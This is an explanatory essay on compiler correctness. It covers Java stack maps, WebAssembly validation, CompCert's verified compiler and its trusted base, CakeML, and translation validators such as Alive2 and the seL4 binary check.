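The most widely used certificates of this kind are in Java class files. These contain *bytecode*, instructions for a virtual machine that keeps intermediate values on a stack and named values in local variables. Before running a class from an untrusted source, the virtual machine must check that the code never, for instance, treats an integer as the address of an object. Java's original verifier inferred the types itself. Wherever two paths met, it combined the types from both, and if the result differed from the types it had previously recorded there, it rechecked the instructions that followed. Loops could make it check the same code several times.

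In the late 1990s Eva Rose proposed *lightweight bytecode verification*, in which the producer does this inference and ships the result in the class file as a *stack map*, which lists the types in the local variables and on the stack at the places where execution paths can meet. For example, a method might take a boolean b, an Integer i and a Double d, and return i if b is true and d otherwise. Its declared return type is Number, which in Java includes both Integer and Double.

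| Line | Instruction | Stack according to the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push b | |
| 2 | Remove the top value; go to line 5 if it was false | |
| 3 | Push i | |
| 4 | Go to line 6 | |
| 5 | Push d | Empty |
| 6 | Return the top value | One Number |

The map also gives the types of the local variables, which do not change here. The checker goes through the lines in order. Line 1 pushes b and line 2 removes it, so the stack is empty on a jump to line 5, as the map requires. On the other path, line 3 pushes an Integer and line 4 jumps to line 6. The map requires a Number there, and an Integer is a Number. The checker then starts line 5 with the empty stack given by the map. Line 5 pushes a Double, which is also a Number, as the map requires at line 6. At line 6 the checker assumes only that the top value is a Number, which is what the method must return. It has checked each instruction once,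 without having to work out what Integer and Double have in common.

A false map does not help the producer. If the entry for line 6 were "one Integer", the path through line 5 would fail because it arrives with a Double. If the entry were "one Object", the type that covers every Java object, both paths would pass but the return would fail, since not every Object is a Number. Loop invariants constrain the producer in the same way, and Necula describes the data that Sun's KVM required in its code as loop invariants. The KVM was a virtual machine for phones and other small devices, which had little memory for type inference. Stack maps entered the main edition of Java with version 6 in 2006, and class files in the version 7 format or later cannot fall back on the old inference.

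The compiler can produce these types from the source program. In *Verified Bytecode Verification and Type-Certifying Compilation*, Klein and Strecker used Isabelle to prove that a compiler for a subset of Java can emit a type certificate with its bytecode, and that the bytecode is always type-correct. The verifier therefore never rejects such a compiler's output for a type error.

Java's certificate, the stack map, covers only the bytecode. After checking the bytecode, most virtual machines translate it into machine code with a just-in-time compiler, and an error in that compiler can open a security hole that the stack map cannot prevent. Touchstone's consumer checks the final machine code, so it does not have to trust any compiler.

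### WebAssembly

WebAssembly, a bytecode that browser makers designed in the 2010s for running compiled programs on web pages, builds the type annotations into the instructions. A program consists of nested blocks, loops and conditionals, and it can jump only to the end of an enclosing block or the start of an enclosing loop. Each construct declares the types of the values it takes from the stack and of those it leaves there. A conditional that chooses between two integers, for example, declares that it leaves one integer, and the validator checks each branch against that declaration. The validator needs no separate stack map and goes through the code once.

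Validation does not show that memory accesses are in range. A WebAssembly program normally has its own region of memory, and the browser stops any access outside it at run time, often with help from the processor's memory protection. The scheme therefore combines a certificate with a sandbox. A C program compiled to WebAssembly can still run past the end of one of its arrays and overwrite its own data, an error that Touchstone's proofs would rule out.

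### Why general safety proofs stayed rare

Java and WebAssembly programs now routinely carry type annotations, but few people have ever run a program that came with a general safety proof. One well-documented reason is that somebody has to write the proof. Necula calls producing the annotations and proofs the most notable challenge for his method, and expects it to get harder as the policy becomes more complex. Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues likewise write in *Certificate Translation for Optimizing Compilers* that certificates for safety properties can be built automatically, but that richer properties often require a person to work with a prover.

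Necula's example of a policy beyond type safety forbids a program to send anything over the network after it has read a local file. His system can express this because the program that computes the verification condition records the history of calls and, at every call to *send*, adds the condition that no call to *read* came before it. But an ordinary type system doesn't track the order of calls, so the compiler has no information about it to pass on. Somebody has to find invariants that track the history through every loop and function, and before AI models could do this, a specialist usually did.

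Proof size was also a documented problem, but probably not the decisive one, because proof-carrying code did not spread even after oracle strings had largely solved that problem for Java by 2001. Adapting a compiler was not prohibitively difficult either, at least for types. In *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers*, Condit, Chen and colleagues (2008) made the output of a large compiler with extensive optimisations verifiable.

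The lack of an agreed policy is partly documented. Necula warned in 1997 that consumers would all need to adopt the same logic. In *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel and Felten (2001) were still working out how to specify policies, ensure that they are consistent, and reason about whether the host meets its own obligations. That this held the method back is an inference, though the contrast with Java supports it. Sun controlled Java's type rules, class-file format and main compiler, so it could add stack maps and later require them. The browser makers agreed on the rules for WebAssembly, but nobody had similar authority over machine code for ordinary computers.

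The claim that other methods removed the demand for proofs is also an inference, based on their low overhead. The network policy needs only a flag that *read* sets and *send* tests, which takes negligible time compared with sending a message. Packet filters with proofs were much faster than interpreted filters but not much faster than filters with inserted checks, and just-in-time compilers have since removed much of the speed penalty for bytecode. A signature adds even less overhead and works for any program. Proofs are more useful where a run-time check would come too late. Necula mentions a guarantee that an interrupt routine finishes within a given number of instructions, but a compiler cannot derive that guarantee from the types of an ordinary program.

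## What does a verified compiler guarantee?

The error that slipped past Touchstone's certifier changed what a program computed without making it unsafe. In such a *miscompilation*, the compiler accepts a correct source program and silently produces an executable that does something else. Commercial compilers make these errors too. The manual of CompCert, a verified C compiler, cites several studies. In 1995 the makers of the Nullstone test suite found faulty integer division in twelve of twenty compilers. A decade later Eric Eide and John Regehr tested thirteen C compilers on volatile variables, which can stand for hardware devices, so the compiled code must preserve every read and write. All thirteen compilers sometimes generated wrong code.

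In everyday software, programmers' mistakes far outnumber compiler bugs. Miscompilation does more harm when someone has proved something about the source program. Suppose a proof shows that a loop never reads past the end of an array of n elements, because the loop runs only while i < n. If the compiler turns < into ≤, the executable reads one element too many. The proof still holds for the source program, but not for the executable. Makers of safety-critical software therefore often turn off the compiler's optimisations and have people review the generated assembly code, which Leroy considers costly and only a partial solution.

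Xavier Leroy and his colleagues began work on the CompCert compiler at the French research institute Inria in the 2000s. They wrote most of it in the language of the proof assistant Coq and used Coq to prove that it does not miscompile.

### The theorem

CompCert's proof requires the compiler to preserve a program's *observable behaviour*, which consists of whether the program finishes, how it finishes, and an ordered trace of its input and output operations, including every access to a volatile variable. S ⇓ B means that program S can run with behaviour B. A program "goes wrong" if it does something that the C standard leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array, and it is safe if it can never go wrong.

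Requiring S and its compiled code C to have exactly the same behaviours would be too strict. The C language does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the two halves of f() + g(). Suppose x starts at 0, f adds 1 to x and returns x, and g subtracts 1 from x and returns x. The sum is 1 + 0 = 1 if f runs first and −1 + 0 = −1 if g runs first. The source program has both behaviours, but the executable has only one because the compiler picks an order. Compilers also delete computations whose results are never used. If a program computes 1/0 and never uses the result, the source goes wrong, but the compiled code may skip the division and finish normally.

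Leroy's definition allows for both. If Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, the theorem for all S and C is:

Comp(S) = OK(C) and S safe ⇒ for every B, (C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

If compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, the executable can do only what the source program allows. A certifying compiler could turn a payroll program into a safe program that does nothing, but that result would violate this theorem because the payroll program's output would be missing from the trace.

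C therefore meets any specification of observable behaviour that all behaviours of S meet, so a proof about the source carries over to the executable. The theorem is stronger than that. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives the example of a program that has to print a prime number. If the source prints 7 and the compiled code prints 11, both meet the specification, but the theorem rules out this change. Because the stronger requirement does not mention any particular specification, one proof covers them all.

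The condition that S is safe matters a great deal for untrusted code. In *Verified compilation*, Blazy (2023) shows a program that creates a two-element array and prints the third element. CompCert's interpreter, which follows the formal definition of C, stops at the invalid access and reports undefined behaviour. The compiled program usually prints an arbitrary number and continues. A hostile programmer can therefore still write a C program that overruns its memory, and CompCert will compile it. To rule this out, the consumer needs a separate proof or analysis of the source.

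Running time and memory use are not part of observable behaviour either. Cryptographic programmers, for example, avoid "if (secret) return y; else return x" because an attacker who times the program may learn which branch it took. They compute the same result with bit operations, but a compiler could turn those back into a branch without violating the theorem. Blazy and colleagues had to prove separately, for a modified CompCert, that compilation preserves this discipline.

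### A compiler small enough to prove in full

Blazy introduces the proof method with a compiler for sums. An expression is a number n, a variable x, or a sum a₁ + a₂ of two smaller expressions. The target machine keeps its numbers on a stack and has three instructions:

- **push n** puts the number n on top of the stack.
- **load x** puts the value of the variable x on top.
- **add** removes the top two numbers and puts their sum on top.

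The compiler has one rule for each kind of expression.

| Expression | Compiled code |
|---|---|
| n | push n |
| x | load x |
| a₁ + a₂ | The code for a₁, then the code for a₂, then add |

The expression `2 + 3` compiles to `push 2`, `push 3`, `add`. Starting empty, the stack holds 2 after the first instruction, 3 above 2 after the second, and 5 after the third.

The theorem is that, for every expression a, running its code from an empty stack leaves only the value of a on the stack. To prove it, one proves a stronger claim by induction, that for *every* stack σ, running the code for a from σ leaves σ with the value of a on top. One proves this for numbers and variables, then for a₁ + a₂ on the assumption that it is true for a₁ and a₂. Assuming only the original theorem for a₁ and a₂ would not be enough, because it covers only empty stacks, and in 2 + 3 the code for 3 starts when the stack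 already contains 2.

- **Numbers.** The code for n is push n, which puts n on top of σ.
- **Variables.** The code for x is load x, which puts the value of x on top of σ.
- **Sums.** Let v₁ and v₂ be the values of a₁ and a₂. By the assumption for a₁, the first part of the code leaves v₁ on top of σ. The assumption for a₂ is true of every stack, including this one, so the second part leaves v₂ above v₁ above σ. Then add replaces the top two numbers with v₁ + v₂, the value of a₁ + a₂.

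The original theorem is the case in which σ is empty. Three short arguments thus cover infinitely many expressions, however deeply nested.

The proof would also expose a mistake in the compiler. Suppose someone adds subtraction, with an instruction that subtracts the top number from the one below it, but compiles a₁ − a₂ by putting the code for a₂ first. The new case of the proof must show that the result is v₁ − v₂, but the machine produces v₂ − v₁. These differ unless v₁ = v₂, so the case can't be proved, although testing only 4 − 4 would not reveal the mistake.

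Researchers first checked a proof of this kind by machine in 1972, and students now do it as an exercise.

### From expressions to programs that may never end

Every sum has a value, but a program with loops may run forever, and then it has no final result to compare. CompCert's proofs therefore compare the two programs step by step. A program's *state* consists of its position in the code and the contents of its variables and memory. For each compiler pass, the person doing the proof defines when a source state s corresponds to a state c of the compiled code, written s ~ c, and proves three things:

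1. The two programs start in corresponding states.
2. If s ~ c and the source takes a step from s to s′, the compiled code can go from c to some c′ with the same input and output, and s′ ~ c′.
3. If s ~ c and the source has finished in s, the compiled code has finished in c with the same exit code.

Such a proof is called a *simulation*, and textbooks draw its second part as a square with the four states at its corners. Stacking these squares covers a run of any length, including one that never ends. The correspondence plays the same role in reasoning about two programs as a loop invariant does in reasoning about a single program.

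The compiled code may need several steps to match one step of the source. If we add an instruction that pops the top number off the stack and stores it in x, the assignment x := x + 1 becomes load x, push 1, add, store x. In Blazy's example, a source state and a machine state correspond if the variables have the same values, the stack is empty, and the machine is at the code for whatever the source program does next. The states do not correspond partway through the four instructions, but they do again after the last one.

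The compiled program may also take no steps to match a step of the source program, because the compiler has removed something that has no effect. This opens a loophole. Suppose a faulty compiler deletes the endless loop "while true, do nothing". Each step of the source loop then corresponds to zero steps of the compiled code, and the states still correspond after each one, even though the source runs forever and the compiled code goes on to the next instruction.

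Leroy closes the loophole with a *measure*, a whole number (0 or higher) assigned to each source state. Whenever the source takes a step and the compiled code takes none, the measure must decrease. It cannot decrease forever, so the source can take only finitely many steps before the compiled code takes one. The faulty compiler has no valid measure because the loop returns the source to its starting state, whose measure would have to be smaller than itself.

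Most of the work lies in finding the right correspondence. Register allocation is a good example. Earlier passes use as many temporary variables as they like, and this pass has to fit them into the processor's few registers. Take these three lines, with x = 4:

- t1 := x + 1
- t2 := t1 × 2
- return t2

The compiler can put t1 and t2 in the same register, which then contains 5 after the first line and 10 after the second. An obvious correspondence would require every temporary to equal its register, but after the second line t1 is 5 and its register contains 10. The compiled code is nevertheless right, because the program never uses t1 again. Leroy's correspondence therefore covers only the temporaries that are *live*, meaning that the program may still read their present values. With this definition the rest of the proof is routine. (CompCert leaves the choice of registers to unproved code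 and has a proved checker test the result.)

CompCert's definition of C gives each variable a separate block of memory. A program that tries to access memory outside a block has no next state, much as Necula and Lee's abstract machine got stuck on a forbidden access. The compiler moves some variables into registers and places others together in one larger block, so the correspondence also has to record where each old block now lies.

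These simulations show that the compiled code has every behaviour of a safe source program, but the theorem is the converse, that every behaviour of the compiled code is a behaviour of the source. The converse follows because machine code has only one behaviour for given inputs. Suppose the compiled code has behaviour B′. A safe source program has some behaviour B, and by the simulation the compiled code also has B, so B′ = B. This argument fails where the compiler chooses an order for f() + g(), because −1 is a possible result of the source but may not be a possible result of the compiled code. For that step the developers had to prove the converse directly.

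CompCert consists of many passes, each with its own simulation. Suppose one pass turns S into an intermediate program I and the next turns I into C. If either pass reports an error, compilation stops. Otherwise, if S is safe, so is I. Every behaviour of C is then a behaviour of I, and therefore of S, so the two passes together satisfy the theorem. This means someone can improve one pass without changing the proofs of the others, as long as its input and output languages stay the same. However, every intermediate language needs an exact definition.

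### CompCert in use

In 2009 the whole CompCert development was 42,000 lines of Coq and had taken about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the language definitions 10%, and the proof 76%, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. Leroy describes the compilation techniques as textbook material from the early 1990s. Today CompCert has 15 verified passes and 8 intermediate languages, and generates code for PowerPC, ARM, x86 and RISC-V.

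CompCert produces reasonably fast code. In Leroy's 2009 tests on a PowerPC processor, programs compiled with it ran more than twice as fast as with the GNU C compiler (GCC) without optimisation. They were 7% slower than with GCC's first level of optimisation and 12% slower than with its second, though Leroy cautions that the test suite was small. According to the current manual, CompCert's code is still about 10% slower than GCC 11's at the first level on a 64-bit ARM processor. The gap is larger for matrix computations because CompCert does not yet optimise loops.

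For critical software, the more relevant comparison is often with unoptimised code. AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, describes flight-control software of about 125,000 lines whose developers first used GCC with optimisation off. As they added functions, they struggled to keep the program within its time limits. CompCert allowed such users to optimise their code while keeping the assurance for which they had avoided optimisation.

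CompCert has also compiled software for emergency power generators. In early 2026 it qualified for use on a computer in the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. This was the first time makers of critical avionics software could claim credit for their choice of compiler under DO-178C, the standard for approving such software. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), formal verification of the source can now replace some tests of the executable. CompCert's developers call the qualification "a huge effort", so a machine-checked proof alone did not satisfy the regulators' process. The latest version, 3.17, came out in February 2026.

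### What CompCert still trusts

The theorem starts from a C program that CompCert has already parsed and ends with a data structure that describes assembly instructions. By the manual's estimate, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms lie between these two points. The rest belongs to the trusted base, and Monniaux and Boulmé went through it looking for errors. They found several, all outside the verified parts. (Random testing has had a similar result.)

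| Trusted part | Its task | An error found there |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | Simplify the parsed program and add types | An array got 3 bytes instead of 4, because the compiler confused two variables with the same name |
| Expansion | Replace commands such as "copy this block" with real instructions | On four processor families, some copies compiled to wrong code without any warning |
| Printing | Write out each instruction as text for the assembler | Some instructions that multiply and add had their operands in the wrong order |
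| Register declarations | List the registers that each such command overwrites | The lists for three processor families left some registers out |

The proof assumes that the register declarations are correct. A person writes by hand that a certain command overwrites, say, registers 1 and 2, and the proof takes this as a fact about the processor. If the command also overwrites register 3, the theorem describes a processor that behaves differently from the real one. Monniaux and Boulmé think none of these omissions made CompCert generate wrong code, since it happened not to keep lasting values in the registers concerned. But someone could have added a common optimisation that keeps values there, proved it correct in Coq, and still obtained a compiler that generates wrong code.

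Several other things have to be right:

- **The preprocessor, assembler and linker.** These are outside programs. AbsInt sells a tool that compares the finished executable with CompCert's assembly code on some processors.
- **Extraction.** Coq translates the compiler into the programming language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler turns that into an executable. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no error here that would make CompCert miscompile.
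- **Memory allocation.** The proof assumes that a program's requests for memory always succeed.
- **Code from other compilers.** The theorem is about a program that CompCert compiled in full, whereas real programs also call libraries that other compilers produced.
- **The definition of C.** A proof about the source carries over only if it uses the same definition as CompCert.

The last point has kept at least one prominent project from relying on CompCert. Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, objects that seL4's proofs are in Isabelle, which uses a different logic from CompCert's, and that nobody can be certain the two projects' definitions of C agree.

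Monniaux and Boulmé observe that researchers worked hard to remove extraction from the trusted base, while most of the errors were in the dull final stage that expands and prints instructions. They recommend testing that stage systematically and checking CompCert's description of each processor against the real one. CompCert's developers have extended the proof to some parts that previously had to be trusted, including most of the parser in 2014 and C's bit fields (variables that occupy only part of a word) in 2021. They cannot do this for preprocessing, for example, because it has no mathematical specification to prove it against.

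### CakeML

CakeML, which researchers in Britain began around 2012, leaves less unverified at both the start and end of compilation. It compiles a large part of Standard ML. The proof covers the parser and type checker and extends to the bytes of machine code for six kinds of processor, so CakeML needs no trusted printing stage or outside assembler. In *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019) also verified the garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory while a program runs, and the routines for arithmetic on very large numbers. The code CakeML generates runs at speeds comparable to code from other ML compilers.

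CakeML also does without trusted extraction, because it can compile programs inside the proof assistant HOL4. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, explains how this works. The compiler is a mathematical function called *compile*, and HOL4 can evaluate it on a particular program and record the result as a theorem:

compile(program) = these bytes

Together with the general theorem about *compile*, this implies that any property proved of the program's behaviour also holds for those bytes. The final theorem does not mention the compiler, so readers can understand it without knowing how the compiler works.

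The developers then applied the method to the compiler itself. A separate tool translated the function *compile* into a CakeML program and proved that the two behave alike. HOL4 evaluated *compile* on that program, producing machine code that provably implements the compiler. For one small processor, Silver, the project also proved that the hardware design correctly executes its instructions.

The theorem allows the compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory, because ML programs can use lists and numbers of any size but a real machine has finite memory. Even a program that stopped immediately with an out-of-memory error would satisfy this version of the theorem. The developers later added a method for proving how much memory a particular program needs, which removes this exception for programs whose authors do the extra proof.

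### What the proof costs

An executable from a verified compiler comes without a certificate, so a consumer who gets one from a stranger cannot tell which compiler produced it and has no more reason to trust it than any other executable. The consumer has to compile the source or trust whoever did.

The initial work on CompCert took three person-years, compared with three person-months for Touchstone, whose certificates established only type safety. Each new optimisation adds more work. In 2009, the specification and proof of a typical pass took 1,500 to 3,000 lines of Coq. This favours compilers that are simple and rarely change, and helps explain why CompCert still has no loop optimisations. Verification may take less work now that AI models can write such proofs, as Claude Code did for the compiler in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026).

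The developers of CompCert and CakeML designed their compilers to be proved correct, with many small passes and an exact definition for each intermediate language. Tan and colleagues write that verifying a compiler without such a design would be "a prohibitive amount of work in practice". Kanabar (2023) counted only two general-purpose compilers with end-to-end proofs, CompCert and CakeML, and according to CompCert's manual, its proof does not quite reach either end of the compilation process. Most C programmers use compilers such as GCC, which were not designed to be proved correct.

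## Can each run of an unverified compiler be checked instead?

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation* (1998), introduced checking each compilation's output against its input. They wanted to avoid redoing a compiler's correctness proof after every minor revision, because having to do so tends to freeze the compiler's design.

Pnueli and colleagues' validator has two parts. An analyser reads the source program and the compiled code and looks for a proof that the code correctly implements the source. If it finds one, it passes the proof to a small checker. Otherwise it produces a counterexample, a run on which the two programs behave differently. They kept the checker so simple that people could almost verify it by reading it.

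One validator checks each run of a compiler that translates Signal, a language for control systems that run indefinitely, into C. For example, one Signal program reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number, so the inputs 3 and 5 produce 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The Signal program produces each output in a single step, but the C code takes several statements, and partway through them its variables match no state of the Signal program. The validator therefore compares the programs at one line near the end of the C loop, where the variables do match, and proves that each pass through the loop corresponds to one step that the source allows. CompCert's developers proved the same kind of simulation, but this proof covers only the program being compiled.

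The analyser can find this correspondence automatically because the compiled code always follows the same pattern of reading any inputs that are due, computing the outputs, writing them and updating its stored values. A wrong guess about the pattern leads only to a failed proof.

### An optimisation that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a compiler replaces (x × 2) / 2 with x, where x is an unsigned 8-bit number. These numbers run from 0 to 255 and wrap around at 256. If x is 128, doubling it gives 0, so the original expression gives 0 but the replacement gives 128. The replacement is wrong for every x from 128 upwards.

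Signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, and C leaves signed overflow undefined. Under that rule, the original expression has a defined result only if x lies between −64 and 63, and the result is then x. For any other x the compiler may do what it likes, so the replacement is allowed. (C actually widens 8-bit numbers before multiplying them. In a real C program the same contrast appears between `unsigned int` and `int`, and with 32 bits the smallest failing unsigned value is 2³¹.)

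The reverse replacement, from x to (x × 2) / 2, is wrong for signed numbers too, because it overflows at x = 100 and the source does not. A validator therefore checks the one-way condition in CompCert's theorem, that the compiled code does only what a safe source program allows. Lopes and Regehr call this *refinement* in *Alive2 Part 1*.

A validator can give this question to an *SMT solver*, an automatic prover for formulas about numbers, bit-vectors and arrays. It asks the solver for a counterexample, an x for which

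source(x) is defined ∧ (target(x) is undefined ∨ target(x) ≠ source(x))

Here the target is simply x, which is always defined, so the formulas become:

| Numbers | Formula | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | ((x × 2) mod 256) / 2 ≠ x | Satisfiable, for example with x = 128 |
| Signed | −128 ≤ x × 2 ≤ 127 ∧ (x × 2) / 2 ≠ x | Unsatisfiable |

"Satisfiable" means a counterexample exists, and the solver supplies one. "Unsatisfiable" means none of the 256 possible values is a counterexample, which proves the replacement correct. The solver may also run out of time, which leaves it unknown whether the replacement is correct.

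The solver can treat x as eight unknown bits, b₇ to b₀, instead of trying all 256 values. Doubling moves every bit one place to the left and drops b₇. Unsigned halving moves the bits back and puts 0 at the top, so the result differs from x exactly when b₇ = 1. Signed halving instead copies the sign bit, which is b₆ after the doubling, so the result differs from x exactly when b₇ ≠ b₆. The doubling also overflows in exactly those cases. The signed formula therefore can't be satisfied, because it requires both no overflow (b₇ = b₆) and a different result (b₇ ≠ b₆). The argument is just as short for 64 bits, although multiplying two unknown 64-bit numbers produces a far larger formula.

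### Validating GCC

Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, checked the output of GCC, which, unlike the Signal compiler, optimised programs. GCC transformed a program in up to 13 passes. Without changing the compiler, Necula had it print the program after each pass and compared each version with the one before. Two versions of a function counted as equivalent if they made the same calls and returned the same values, with the same memory contents at each call and return.

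One of his examples is a loop that stores g × i + 3 in a[i] for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. An optimiser can avoid the multiplication by keeping a running value r that starts at 3 and grows by g on each pass. To accept this change, the validator has to find the equation r = g × i + 3. The equation is true at the start, when i = 0 and r = 3. If it is true before a pass, then r + g = g × (i + 1) + 3, so it is still true afterwards.

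This argument holds only if storing a value in a[i] never changes g. The store could change g if i were past the end of the array and g were at that location in memory. GCC ignores this possibility, as many C compilers do, and Necula's validator had to ignore it too. In general, the validator must implement every rule of algebra and memory that the compiler uses, or it will reject correct code.

Necula ran the validator while compiling GCC itself (5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions). The validator covered branch optimisation, the removal of repeated computations, loop optimisations, register allocation and instruction scheduling. When compiling GCC, it failed to prove 0.01% of the conditions it generated for scheduling and 0.1% for register allocation, but more than 3% for loop optimisations and the removal of repeated computations. A function has many conditions, so for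 some optimisations about 10% of functions caused a false alarm, which in a program the size of GCC leaves nearly 600 functions for a person to examine.

The validator took about four times as long as the compiler pass it was checking. It exposed two known bugs in an older version of GCC, but for one of them it also raised three false alarms, in a program of only 100 lines. Necula presented the tool as an aid for compiler developers, and a false-alarm rate of 10% would make it poorly suited to deciding whether to accept finished programs. Still, he showed that one person could build a validator for a real compiler in 10,500 lines of code, about the size of a single GCC pass.

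### Hints from the compiler

Necula's validator had to infer what GCC had done, although GCC already had that information. In *Credible Compilers* (1999), Rinard proposed that the compiler instead produce a proof for each program that it had preserved the program's meaning. Rinard and Marinov worked out the logic for languages like C in *Credible Compilation with Pointers*.

In one example, a program stores 2 × i at the address in p, and the compiler replaces this with a direct assignment to the variable g. The compiler also supplies a two-part proof. The first part shows that p contains the address of g whenever the program reaches that line, and the second uses this fact to show that g ends up with the same value in both versions. A simple checker examines the proof after each transformation, and if the proof is wrong, the compiler can discard the transformation and keep the code it had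 before.

These proofs establish that the compiled code does what the source does, whereas Touchstone's certificates established only that it was safe. Rinard and Marinov expected compilers to become less reliable as a result, because developers could release them sooner and accept passes from strangers once a faulty transformation could no longer corrupt a program without being detected.

The drawback is that someone has to extend every optimisation so that it produces proofs. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) did this for parts of LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, Rust and Swift, and proved their checker correct in Coq. They found four new miscompilation bugs in two optimisations, so the work was useful even in a mature compiler. But unlike ordinary translation validation, this approach requires access to the compiler's code and the cooperation of its developers.

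### Proving the validator

A bug in the validator could let a miscompilation through. Proving the validator sound prevents this. Leroy showed that an unverified compiler with a proved validator amounts to a verified compiler, although the combination may refuse to compile a correct program.

Tristan and Leroy (2008), in *Formal verification of translation validators*, did this in Coq for two kinds of instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. Take these three lines:

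- a := m[p]
- b := x + 1
- c := a × b

A scheduler might move the second line to the top so that the processor can start the addition before it needs anything from memory. To check this change, a validator can run both versions *symbolically*, recording each register's final value as a formula over the starting values. Both orders give c = m[p] × (x + 1), and they agree on a and b, so the validator accepts the change. If the scheduler moved the third line above the second, the formula for c would contain the old value of b, and the validator would reject the change.

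The soundness proof has to show that sequences with matching formulas have the same effect from every starting state. These formulas can grow very quickly. After thirty repetitions of x := x + x, the formula for x written out in full contains over a billion copies of the starting value. According to *Formally Verified Superblock Scheduling*, Tristan and Leroy's checker took exponential time, which is why it never entered the main version of CompCert. Six and colleagues solved the problem in 2020 with a method, proved correct, that stores each distinct subformula only once.

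The main version of CompCert does use a verified validator for register allocation. The Hasp Project slides describe checking each allocation as much easier than stating and proving precisely what the allocator does. But a rejection matters more here than in scheduling. If a schedule fails the check, a compiler can leave the instructions in their original order, but it cannot skip register allocation, so it has to stop with an error.

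### Alive2

Alive2, which checks LLVM's optimisations, is probably the most widely used validator for a mainstream compiler. LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++ and hundreds of active contributors, and Lopes, Lee and colleagues (*Alive2*, 2021) considered a correctness proof for all of it impractical. Their tool takes a function in LLVM's intermediate language before and after an optimisation, turns the question of whether the new version refines the old one into formulas like those above, and passes them to the SMT solver Z3.

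Alive2 *unrolls* loops by copying the body a fixed number of times, and it ignores any execution that needs more iterations. The right number depends on the optimisation. For example, if LLVM merges 32 iterations of a loop into one, Alive2 has to unroll the original loop 64 times to cover two iterations of the new one.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own test suite, which LLVM almost always passed. They found 121 violations, 15 of which came from errors in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. They reported 47 new bugs, and developers had fixed 28 by the time of publication. One bug arose when LLVM optimised the sum of four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d. LLVM computed a + c and b + d side by side and added the results, but kept a flag that later passes read as a guarantee that the additions never overflow. With 100, −100, 100 and −100, adding from left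 to right gives 0, 100 and 0, with no overflow. The optimised version begins with 100 + 100, which does overflow, so the fix was to drop the flag.

Some violations revealed disagreement about what the language means. LLVM's documentation was vague about how one conditional instruction treats undefined values. Lopes and colleagues found that different parts of the compiler relied on different interpretations, which had already caused miscompilations in real programs. A validator needs a single definition, so they had to get the developers to agree on one. Their work led to eight corrections to LLVM's reference manual.

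Whole programs were harder than unit tests. Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs with full optimisation, allowed Z3 one minute per query, and checked every function that an optimisation had changed:

| Result | gzip | SQLite | All five programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct within the loop bound | 884 | 2,314 | 5,364 |
| Found incorrect | 4 | 38 | 84 |
| Out of time | 905 | 2,102 | 5,472 |
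| Out of memory | 60 | 100 | 462 |
| Used features Alive2 did not support | 754 | 7,543 | 12,840 |

Alive2 thus settled less than a quarter of the cases. Better language support would reduce the largest group, but a longer time limit would do little for the timeouts, because raising it from one minute to five increased the number of successful proofs by less than 5%.

Alive2 can approve a translation that contains a bug. Lopes and colleagues wanted no false alarms, because compiler developers would not tolerate many, and they accepted that the tool would miss some bugs. On 36 known LLVM bugs, chosen at random from other people's reports, Alive2 missed seven. One appeared only after about 65,000 passes through a loop, another involved an infinite loop, and the other five were missed because Alive2 uses a simplified treatment of memory. Alive2 is therefore not a sound checker for all LLVM code,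 and a consumer who needs a guarantee cannot treat its approval as a certificate. It has still been very successful at finding bugs. *GCC Translation Validation* (2022) describes a much simpler tool with a similar design that found a few bugs in GCC.

### The seL4 binary

The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel had proved about 9,500 lines of C correct in Isabelle. They wanted the proof to cover the machine code too, so a bug finder was not enough. CompCert's definition of C might differ from theirs, so Sewell, Myreen and Klein kept GCC and checked its output against the same formal version of the source that the existing proofs used (*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, 2013).

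They work from both ends towards a common language of simple graphs. On one side, they translate the formal version of the C program into a graph. On the other, a decompiler in the proof assistant HOL4 turns the machine code into mathematical functions and proves, from a detailed model of the ARM processor, that each function describes its code correctly. Take a C function that returns (i + j) / 2 for unsigned numbers. GCC compiles it into an addition and a shift to the right, and the decompiler produces

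avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1

An SMT solver then has to confirm that the shift and the division give the same result.

Whereas Alive2 puts a general bound on loops, the tool built by Sewell and colleagues looks for a point in the C loop and a point in the machine-code loop that the two programs reach in step. It then proves by induction that the variables match each time the programs reach these points. If the compiler has completely unrolled a short loop, the tool first proves how many passes the loop can make and then compares the programs without induction.

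| | Optimisation level 1 | Optimisation level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Not completed for other reasons | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At GCC's optimization level 1, the proofs covered every function that the source-level verification had covered. Of the 26 functions left out, 21 controlled the hardware directly and had also been left out of the earlier proofs, three had nested loops, and two contained hardware operations. At level 2, GCC merged more functions and rearranged loops more heavily, so often no matching points could be found. Staying at level 1 made seL4 15–20% slower.

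The team also had to edit the source slightly, for instance to remove unused bytes between the fields of some data structures. It found no compiler bugs but did find small mismatches between the compiler's assumptions and the formal version of C.

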